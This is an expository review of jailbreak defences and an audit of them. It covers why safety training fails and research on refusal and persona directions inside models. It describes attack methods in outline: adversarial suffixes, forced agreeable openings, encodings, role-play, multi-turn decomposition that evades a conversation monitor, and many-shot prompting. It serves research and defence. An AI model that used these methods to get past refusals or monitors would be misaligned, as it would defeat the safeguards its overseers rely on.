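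The vote magnifies the effect of the random changes on a single copy. Adding copies makes the defence almost certain to succeed if *α* is well above one half, and less likely to succeed if *α* is well below it. At *α* = 0.05, two copies would stop the attack 9.75% of the time, because the attack only has to fail on one of them to produce a tie, which counts as a success for the defence. Ten copies would almost never stop it.

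To calculate *α*, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable": the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters change, and works otherwise. *α* is the probability that at least *k* of the random changes fall inside the suffix and alter it. In their experiments with Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If *k* is 8, *α* is about 0.78. They acknowledge that k-instability is a simplification, since a real suffix doesn't fail at an exact number of changes, but their measurements roughly support it.

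Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, an open model, and 51% against Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies and enough changes. An attack that Robey and colleagues adapted to SmoothLLM did no better, although they had to optimise it against a simplified stand-in for the defence.

The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that work through their meaning. A role-play scenario with sixteen wrong characters is still perfectly understandable, so one would expect *α* to be close to zero. SmoothLLM did a little better than that when Robey and colleagues tested it on PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request in fluent language until the target complies. It cut PAIR's success by 60% across four models, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. The rate fell by half for Vicuna and GPT-4 and by a factor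 of 29 for GPT-3.5. Evidently some fluent prompts only just work, and a few wrong characters bring back the refusal. But a defence that lets through half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on GPT-4 isn't much use against someone who can try repeatedly.

SmoothLLM also has drawbacks for honest users. Running ten copies of a prompt takes ten times the computing, and changing the characters makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues found a variant that largely avoids this loss of accuracy by answering the original prompt whenever the vote is safe.

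### Erase-and-Check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes Erase-and-Check, which resembles the removal test but uses a filter in place of the model. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, the method blocks the prompt.

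For a harmful request *P* with a suffix *S* of at most *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*. If the filter would flag *P* by itself, then Erase-and-Check must flag *P* + *S*. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives

E[Erase-and-Check(*P* + *S*)] ≥ E[filter(*P*)], for every *S* of at most *d* tokens,

where each term is 1 for a flagged prompt and 0 for one that passes, so the averages are detection rates. The guarantee covers every possible suffix of that length, including ones that nobody has found yet. A developer can calculate it without running a single attack, by measuring how well the filter detects the bare requests.

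Kumar and colleagues used two filters, one based on Llama 2 and one on DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained for the task. The Llama 2 filter detected 92% of 520 harmful requests and the DistilBERT filter detected all 120 of its test requests, so these are also the guaranteed rates. Without erasing, when Kumar and colleagues ran GCG against the DistilBERT filter, a 12-token suffix reduced its detection rate to zero.

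The attacker might put the added text somewhere other than the end. To cover one block of up to *d* tokens inserted anywhere in a prompt of *n* tokens, Erase-and-Check has to check about *n* × *d* versions. For tokens scattered through the prompt, the number grows as *n* to the power *d*. With the DistilBERT filter, covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Checking more versions also gives the filter more chances to flag harmless text by mistake, though the false alarm rate stayed around 2 or 3% when the added text was a suffix.

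The guarantee applies only if the attack consists of a harmful request plus at most *d* added tokens, and the filter detects the request once those tokens are erased. Some role-play jailbreaks do contain a plain request, but the story around it may run to hundreds of tokens, far more than the 20 or 30 that Kumar and colleagues tested. A poem or a metaphor may contain no plain request, so deleting tokens cannot produce one. The filter may still flag the full prompt as harmful, but in that case erasing tokens did not help.

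### The August 2026 audit

In an audit published as a preprint in August 2026, Pratap and colleagues test these three defences and three others on semantic jailbreaks. For each defence, they wrote down the condition it depends on and predicted the results they would see if semantic attacks violated that condition. They say they fixed the predictions before looking at the data.

Two of the additional defences rewrite the prompt. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the same model fill in the gaps, and votes over seven such copies. Semantic Smoothing votes over seven paraphrases, summaries or similar rewrites. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) claims that this method had the best balance of safety and usefulness among the defences compared. The last defence monitors a conversation across several turns.

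Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts include role-play, hypothetical scenarios and rewordings, and the researchers didn't adapt them to any defence. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The audit has 13,800 records, including 6,000 conversations for the monitor. The other 7,800 reuse the single-turn prompts across models, defences and settings, so they provide far less independent evidence than 7,800 different prompts would.

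The single-turn attack success rates were:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
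| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence, at least for single-turn attacks. The table supports this, since those four models did better with no defence than Granite or Phi-4 did with any of the five defences. However, developers may well have trained the newer models on publicly circulated prompts, so refusing those prompts doesn't show that a model would refuse a new attack.

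The four zeros also left no room for a defence to improve those models' results. Only the Granite and Phi-4 results can therefore show whether the defences help, and even those are noisy.

The perplexity filter didn't flag any prompt at any of five thresholds, in 3,000 records. Pratap and colleagues report that the prompts scored at or below the level of harmless text, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped. Because the filter never flagged anything, comparing results with and without it is a useful check on the noise. Phi-4's rate was 11% with the filter and 24% without it, while Gemma's rose from 0% to 5%.

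Pratap and colleagues mention that a separate heuristic "filtered" 803 of the 3,000 records, but they don't explain what happened to them. Filtering might account for part of Phi-4's fall, but not for Gemma's rise, because removing records doesn't create successful attacks where there were none. Results can apparently differ between runs by several percentage points, and perhaps by more than ten, for reasons unrelated to the defence.

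This undercuts one of the audit's main claims, that SmoothLLM did harm by raising Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typing errors disturb the refusal more than the attack. But Phi-4's rate fell by about as much under the filter that never fired, and the rise is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.03) only without correcting for the table's 30 comparisons. The vote could also raise the rate without any such effect, because a prompt that succeeds on 70% of copies wins a vote of ten about 85% of the time.

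Pratap and colleagues may also be too dismissive of Self-Denoised Smoothing, which cut Granite's rate from 56% to 28%. That is the largest single-turn change in the table and well beyond the differences that noise seems to produce. They argue that filling in the gaps in a role-play prompt mostly reconstructs it, and they describe the defence as adding noise. This is plausible for Phi-4, whose rate rose to 36%, but hiding some of the text probably did weaken the attack on Granite. About 7% of the runs with this defence ended in errors, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

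Pratap and colleagues tested Erase-and-Check by deleting the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. The mean success rate was 13.16% at all three depths. Three separate runs would be unlikely to agree this closely given the noise elsewhere, so the same replies were probably counted three times. The shortened versions of each prompt were also either all marked safe or all marked unsafe. If the attacks had depended on a removable string at the end, the verdict should have changed at some depth for at least a few prompts. The researchers don't make clear whether "unsafe" refers to the filter's verdict or to the model's reply. If it refers to the filter's verdict, the defence should have blocked 91 records that the audit counts as successful jailbreaks.

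The judging adds to the uncertainty. Llama Guard 3 classified each attack as a success or failure, and three people checked a subset of its classifications. Lek and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 labelled the same safe reply unsafe about 21 percentage points more often when it followed a harmful prompt than when it followed a harmless one. Pratap and colleagues gave the judge a written rubric, and it recorded no successes for four undefended models, so the problem can't have been widespread. It could still explain some of the low rates measured with a defence in use.

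### The conversation monitor

The monitor is meant for decomposition attacks, whose messages look harmless one by one. It scores every turn and adds up the evidence. The published monitor doesn't specify how to turn the scores into a decision, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a standard statistical rule called CUSUM:

*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + *ℓ*ᵢ), with *G*₀ = 0

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is positive if the score of turn *i* is more typical of harmful turns than of harmless ones, and negative if it is less typical. The monitor raises an alarm once *G* reaches a threshold *h*. If *h* is 3 and each turn has an *ℓ* of +1, the alarm comes on the third turn, whereas four turns with *ℓ* values of −0.2, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4 only bring *G* to 0.6. CUSUM is proven to detect a change about as quickly as any rule can for a given frequency of false alarms, provided that *ℓ* is negative on average in harmless conversations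 and positive on average once an attack begins. Decomposition is designed to keep *ℓ* from being positive on average during an attack.

The researchers ran 6,000 four-turn conversations, 1,000 per model. Of these, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor missed 2,220 of them (87.9%). It raised an alarm slightly less often in the successful jailbreaks (12.1%) than in the other conversations (15.1%).

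Pratap and colleagues call the alarms in the other conversations false positives, but all 6,000 conversations seem to have been attacks. If so, many of these alarms correctly warned of attacks that failed. The 15.1% therefore isn't a false alarm rate in the usual sense and doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt honest users. This doesn't affect the high miss rate.

It is less clear how far the miss rate applies to the monitor as published, which had a 93% success rate on its developers' benchmark. Pratap and colleagues think the steps in that benchmark were individually more suspicious than theirs. Their choice of stopping rule could also explain the difference, as could their scoring. Half of the conversations were scored by a simple keyword scorer and half by a language model, and the audit reports only the combined result. A keyword scorer would miss polite, harmless-looking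 messages for the same reason a phrase list does. Pratap and colleagues describe separate results for the two scorers as the most important follow-up.

The conversations also changed the ranking of the models. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, complied 75.7% of the time, more than any other model. Qwen went from 0% to 34.9% and Gemma from 0% to 21%, while OLMo rose only from 0% to 5%. The audit has no multi-turn runs without the monitor, so these figures can't show whether the monitor prevented anything, and the attacks differed from the single-turn prompts. Still, they show that a model's record on 100 public prompts is a poor predictor of how it will respond when a user spreads a task over four turns.

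## Why safety training leaves ways off the intended path

Whatever made DeepSeek-R1 refuse the single-turn prompts in the August 2026 audit didn't carry over to the conversations. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two general causes for failures of safety training that researchers still use: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Competing objectives

Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing certain requests. These objectives conflict when a refusal would be an implausible continuation or would violate an instruction that looks harmless.

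Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 by asking it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction is harmless by itself, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal is then unlikely, because few documents in the pre-training data go from eager agreement to refusal. The method worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. That is a difference of seven requests to two, which could be chance, and the method never worked on Claude v1.3. A second test gives better evidence. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when given rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed.

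A fictional role creates the same conflict, because a refusal would break both the user's instruction and the pattern of the story.

Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models or more data can remove this conflict. They point to the published training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which penalised moving too far from the pre-trained model and rewarded predicting ordinary text. Even safety training therefore balanced safety against other goals. They suggest that developers might have to include human values in pre-training.

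### Mismatched generalisation

Pre-training covers far more text than safety training does, so a model learns to handle forms of text in which it has rarely or never been trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues showed this with Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 and 38% against Claude v1.3, but only 3% against the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because it couldn't read them.

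The weakness came with the ability, so Wei and colleagues expect scaling to open new gaps. But scaling also closed some. The most successful public role-play prompt worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

A cipher isn't a semantic jailbreak, but the same explanation fits a change of style. A model may understand metaphors well but have been trained on few refusals of requests written as poems.

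Adding the missing examples to safety training may block one kind of attack but leave others open. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused every harmful request in that form. It also refused a harmless role-play request, so the training seems to have made it somewhat less helpful. Other attacks still worked, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded.

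### How far the two causes explain the failures

Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data and claim only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for these failures are still not understood well enough.

The causes are also hard to tell apart. For example, a user might falsely claim to need something for teaching. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats such claims as a case of competing objectives, because they strengthen the model's pull towards being helpful. But the model might equally comply because its safety training contained too few such false claims. Without the training data, an outsider can't say which explanation is right.

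Combined attacks don't settle the matter either. The 2026 paper uses them to test mismatched generalisation, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists separately may work together. Wei and colleagues had already found combinations very effective. One got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the original requests and 93% of another 317 that the team hadn't seen when designing the attack. However, that combination included both an encoding and instructions that discouraged refusal, so its success doesn't show which cause was responsible.

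A mathematical argument published a few months before *Jailbroken* addresses two questions that neither cause answers: how much text it takes to steer a model, and why a series of unremarkable sentences can do it.

### The mixture argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two components. One mostly writes well-behaved text and the other mostly writes ill-behaved text. If *w* is the starting weight of the ill-behaved component, the model's probability for any text is

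P(text) = *w* · P₋(text) + (1 − *w*) · P₊(text),

where P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved components give the text. Safety training makes *w* small. A prompt then changes the weights according to how well each component predicts it:

odds of the ill-behaved component = *w*/(1 − *w*) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the prompt is more typical of ill-behaved text than of well-behaved text, the ill-behaved component gains weight and so has more influence on what comes next.

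For example, suppose the ill-behaved component starts at 1%, and every sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under it as under the well-behaved one. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each sentence, so after *n* sentences they are (1/99) · 2ⁿ:

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
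| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 8 | 256 to 99 | 72% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

The weight passes one half at the seventh sentence, but that sentence is no more suspicious than the other six. Deleting any one of the seven lowers the weight to 39%, so the attack depends on all seven together. A filter that checks each sentence separately can detect only a factor of two, and plenty of harmless crime fiction would score as high.

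If better training cuts the starting weight a hundredfold, to 0.01%, that only doubles the number of sentences the weight needs to pass one half, from seven to fourteen. With a starting weight of one in a million, it takes twenty sentences.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

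- The model is a mixture of the two components, and *w* is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved component has a negative average score, at most *γ*, after any prompt whatsoever.
- The components stay distinguishable. When the ill-behaved component writes a text, each new sentence favours it over the other by at least *β* on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of probabilities, however long the text already is.

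Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, for any *ε* above zero, with a length of

(1/*β*) · (log(1/*w*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4) sentences.

In the example above, *β* is log 2, or about 0.69. With *ε* set to 0.1, the formula gives about 12 sentences, by which point the ill-behaved component has nearly 98% of the weight.

The theorem concerns only the next sentence the model writes, and one bad sentence is much less than a complete set of dangerous instructions. It also proves only that a suitable prompt exists. The proof builds this prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved component, which a real attacker can't isolate.

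Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common protections. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Returning the best-behaved of several replies adds even less, since the extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of replies.

In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. A refusal is typical of the well-behaved component, so it shifts weight back to that component, and the user needs more text to compensate. This may be one reason automated Crescendo was so effective, since the program could erase a refused question from the conversation and try again. On the mixture account, this removed text that would have made the next refusal more likely, while the replies in which the model had gone along with the user stayed in place and made one less likely.

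### Testing the argument on Llama 2

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They then gave the ordinary chat model increasingly long passages written by the copy. The chat model's predictions moved towards the copy's, and its behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, as their fitted curve predicted. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They found similar results for a second trait, hostility to immigration.

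The estimates are very different from the numbers in the worked example. Across the two traits, the starting weight was between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and an average sentence multiplied the odds by between about 150 and several hundred million. At the upper end, a single sentence is close to decisive. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a short context can overturn safety training, but it doesn't show that many individually weak sentences can do the same. Only the formula supports that claim here, although it matters most for semantic jailbreaks.

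Safety training may also strengthen the effect of each sentence typical of bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues estimated that *β* was about five times larger in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the pre-trained version. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would explain the stronger effect. In the worked example, a *β* five times larger would make each sentence multiply the odds by 32 instead of 2. Three sentences would then be enough, even if the starting weight fell to 0.01%. These estimates come from stand-in models, and Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open.

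### Whether a real model is such a mixture

The first assumption is easy to meet, because one can write any probability distribution as a mixture, for instance by dividing the training data by source. The other two are much harder to meet. It is hard to picture an ill-behaved component that stays that way after every possible prompt, since people who write abuse online also write ordinary thank-you notes.

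Applying the formula to chatbots also raises another problem. It counts the user's sentences as evidence about the character of whoever is replying, but a cruel message from a user shouldn't make the assistant cruel. A model could in principle learn to treat the user's text as information only about the user. Both components would then predict that text equally well, so it wouldn't change their weights. Role tags ought to make this possible, but Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker largely by style, which suggests that current models do it imperfectly.

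Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues tested the mixture idea more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. They derived a curve for this ability from the same reweighting by Bayes' rule, then trained small models from scratch on synthetic text drawn equally from five sources, so the mixture was real and its weights were known. The fitted curve recovered roughly equal starting weights. When fitted to only the first 5% of the data points, it predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the best of three non-Bayesian curves.

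The Bayesian curve lost this advantage when Arora and colleagues fitted the curves to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 16.3%, and the other three curves had errors of 16.0% to 16.8%. The researchers conclude that the behavior of real models is compatible with a mixture, but they don't claim to have proved that the models are mixtures.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also explains in-context learning as a reweighting of hidden concepts. If this explanation is right, a model's behaviour should change slowly at first, then suddenly, then slowly again as examples accumulate, much like the weights in the table above. The paper's experiments showed this S-shaped pattern, which supports the explanation, but many other processes also produce S-shaped curves.

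### What hundreds of examples do

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the effect of context grows with its length. Their prompts contained up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's own question. The attack probably isn't a semantic jailbreak by the fluency test, because an honest user would be unlikely to write hundreds of fake dialogues. But it has no removable attack phrase, and counting the examples makes the influence of context easy to measure.

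With five examples, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0. With 256, it worked consistently. On a separate test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The success of the attack followed a power law:

−log P(harmful reply) = C · *n*⁻ᵃ + K, averaged over many requests,

where *n* is the number of examples and C, *a* and K are constants fitted to the data. The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more probable. To see how this works, take an invented case where *a* is 0.5, K is zero and the left side is 8 with four examples, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03%. Each fourfold increase in examples then halves the left side. The probability rises to 1.8% with 16 examples, 14% with 64 and 37% with 256.

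These models are long out of date, but *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Anil and colleagues then tracked the curve during safety training. Training raised C, so the attack needed more examples, but it didn't reduce *a*, which sets how quickly further examples take effect. In the invented case, an attacker would need four times as many examples if C doubled. Training the model on attacks with up to ten examples gave the same result when the researchers tested it with up to 30. This is close to what the mixture argument predicts if safety training lowers the starting weight but leaves the response to context unchanged.

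Examples about discrimination alone didn't get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but a varied set from every category except deception did. This also fits, because a varied set is better evidence of an assistant that answers anything.

Two other results fit less well. In the worked example, every sentence doubles the odds, but under the measured power law each additional example has less effect than the one before. Wolf and colleagues allow for this with a weaker version of their third assumption, in which the components become harder to distinguish as the text grows. A short warning also had a surprisingly large effect. On requests about deception, a prompt with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Adding demonstrations of refusals reduced this only to 54%, but placing a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The mixture formula can accommodate any result like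 this by giving the warning a large enough ratio, but it can't be used to predict which sentences will have such a large effect.

### Whether training can remove the weakness

A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so ordinary training can make a text extremely unlikely but never impossible. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines the limits that follow from this.

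This doesn't by itself satisfy Wolf and colleagues' assumptions. A model might produce any bad sentence with a tiny probability without containing a component that keeps behaving badly once it starts. Training might therefore break up the ill-behaved component even though it can't make any text impossible.

The evidence so far suggests that safety training makes harmful behaviour less likely at first but mostly doesn't stop examples in the prompt from bringing it back. Arora and colleagues compared the pre-trained and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-trained version started with less weight on harmful behaviour, but after enough examples the weight rose almost as it did in the pre-trained version. In their small synthetic models, more training changed both the starting weights and what the models had learned about each source of training data. One common method,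 which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also damaged what they had learned about the preferred source. Larger models needed more training before the weights shifted. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computing on this stage compared with pre-training, but one pair of 8-billion-parameter models is too little evidence to show what heavier training would do to a current model.

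A developer could also accept a small remaining weight and limit the length of prompts. Wolf and colleagues mention this as a possible protection, since it takes a longer prompt to make a better-trained model misbehave. But the required length grows only with the logarithm of the improvement, and users want long prompts. According to Anil and colleagues, the maximum input of public models grew from about 4,000 tokens to up to 10 million during 2023.

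The remaining option is to make the model less sensitive to context. Anil and colleagues found that in-context learning on harmless tasks follows power laws similar to those for many-shot jailbreaking. They warn that if the same mechanism causes both, suppressing it could make the model worse at learning from a user's legitimate examples. The training would have to stop a model from learning to help with fraud from ten sample frauds, while still letting it learn a house style from ten sample letters. Anil and colleagues don't rule out that a different kind of training could do this.

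Current models seem to differ greatly in how far a conversation can move them, judging by the gap between OLMo and DeepSeek-R1 in the August 2026 audit. The audit doesn't show whether OLMo's training made it resistant or it was just worse at following where the conversation was going.

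## Refusal and persona as directions inside the model

Tests like the August 2026 audit record only what a model writes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the numbers the model computes as it writes each reply. They have found that fairly simple patterns in these numbers accompany refusal and the assistant's character, and that changing a pattern changes the model's behaviour.

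### What an activation direction is

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each, so each list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space along which some property of the model's behaviour varies, such as its tendency to refuse. This is different from the direction of a conversation, which can turn from cooking to chess without the activations moving far along the refusal direction.

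The usual way to find an activation direction is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the activations for each prompt were a list of only two numbers. If the average is (5, 2) for prompts the model refuses and (2, −2) for prompts it answers, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). A list's projection measures how far it lies along this direction, and is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The projection of (5, 2) is 0.6 · 5 + 0.8 · 2 = 4.6, while that of (2, −2) is −0.4.

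Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, but the direction also includes any difference between them besides refusal. If most of the refused prompts concern weapons and most of the answered ones concern cooking, the direction partly represents weapons. Researchers therefore test a direction by steering, or adding it to the activations while the model writes. If refusals increase, and adding a random direction doesn't increase them, the direction influences refusal rather than just correlating with it.

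Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, though the directions are still clearly different.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The chat models they tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing a single direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless instructions. The result suggested that a jailbreak might only need to keep the activations from moving in that direction.

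Later work found different directions for different kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt that a model may decline, including harmful requests, requests for things a model can't do, questions too vague to answer and harmless questions that only sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for vague or impossible requests.

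But steering with any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful prompts and also more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced, such as a statement of policy or a request for missing details. Strong steering made the model refuse almost everything, so similar results at that strength are weak evidence. However, refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts also rose together under weaker steering. Steering towards refusal is therefore much like lowering a filter's threshold.

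Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal better. When Joad and colleagues removed one derived from harmful requests, safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the vague or impossible requests, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, also cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusal. The claim that a single direction controls refusal was therefore too strong, but one direction still seems a reasonable approximation for the safety refusals that jailbreaks try to prevent.

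### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might comply with a harmful request because it didn't detect the harm, or because it detected the harm but didn't refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases by comparing activations at two places in a chat model's input. Activations at the last token of the user's message clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the few fixed tokens the chat format adds after the message clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings were not always strongly correlated.

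Clusters alone could reflect some other difference between the prompts, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models along the harmfulness and refusal directions. The two directions had opposite effects in a task they designed for this test, which is better evidence that the models use the two directions differently. *Minionese* adds that, under some jailbreaks, a model may stop refusing while its activations still represent the request as harmful.

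Reading a model's activations could, in principle, help separate the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed. If the activations mark a request as harmful and the model complies anyway, something has overridden the refusal, which is consistent with competing objectives. If the mark is missing, the model has probably not recognised the request in its unfamiliar form, which would be mismatched generalisation. A poem that hides its purpose in a metaphor might work for either reason, and researchers would have to measure each attack on each model to find out.

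### The Assistant Axis

Refusing is one habit of the assistant character that developers train a model to play. A role-play jailbreak replaces that character with one that may not refuse. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues reported an activation direction for the assistant character in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), a study of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a leviathan, and five system prompts for each role. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Different characters might answer these questions differently. One question, for example, asked for the model's view of people who take credit for others' work. A second language model classified each reply as fully playing the role, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or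 not playing it. The researchers then averaged the activations over each role's replies to get a vector for that role.

Principal component analysis finds the lines along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the line of greatest variation ran from fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost to professional ones such as the reviewer and the consultant. The roles fell in similar positions along it in each model, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues also measured each model's ordinary replies to the same questions, which lay only 3% of the way in from the professional end. On the next nine lines, the ordinary replies were much nearer the middle.

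They then defined the axis directly, by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the ordinary assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles.

This had a similarity above 0.71 to the main line at the middle layer of every model. A high projection means the model is close to its ordinary assistant character.

Steering confirmed that the axis affects which character a model plays. When a system prompt told Qwen to be a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant persona, it claimed to be a human software developer with a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. The far end of the axis therefore represents something like an average of all the other roles, rather than evil.

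The axis also seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers took it from chat models and used it to steer pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, the models more often completed a sentence about their job with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. Assistant training apparently moves a model towards one end of an existing range of characters. This broadly fits the mixture argument's assumption that other behaviour stays available after training.

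The space of characters accounts for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies. The axis is one line within that space, so two conversations can have the same projection onto it and differ in nearly everything else.

### Persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues took their attacks from an existing set of prompts that cast the model as someone likely to help with harm, such as a hacker or a conspiracy theorist. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a role and a question across 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the question. The judge model's ratings matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 samples.

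The gap is large, but it overstates how many refusals the roles overcame. Many of the questions are harmless by themselves, so the model had no reason to refuse them without a role. One asks for good ways to reduce overhead costs and becomes a request for help with tax evasion only because the system prompt gives the model the role of a tax evader. Other questions, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack, are harmful in any setting, and separate rates for these would be more informative. The roles were also in the system prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user can't edit.

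When the researchers steered the models towards the assistant, harmful answers fell significantly while refusals rose only slightly, because the models mostly redirected the question. For instance, Llama was playing an eco-extremist when it was asked about disrupting businesses that harm the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it. Steering towards refusal, by contrast, mainly makes a model decline more often.

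### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can also move along the axis without an attacker. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which Li and colleagues had Llama 2 70B talk to itself and found significant persona drift within eight rounds. Li and colleagues studied personalities assigned by a system prompt, so Lu and colleagues tested whether the default assistant drifts too.

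Three other models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. Each pairing of models had 100 conversations per subject. In coding and writing, the projection fell slightly but stayed within the assistant's range. It fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

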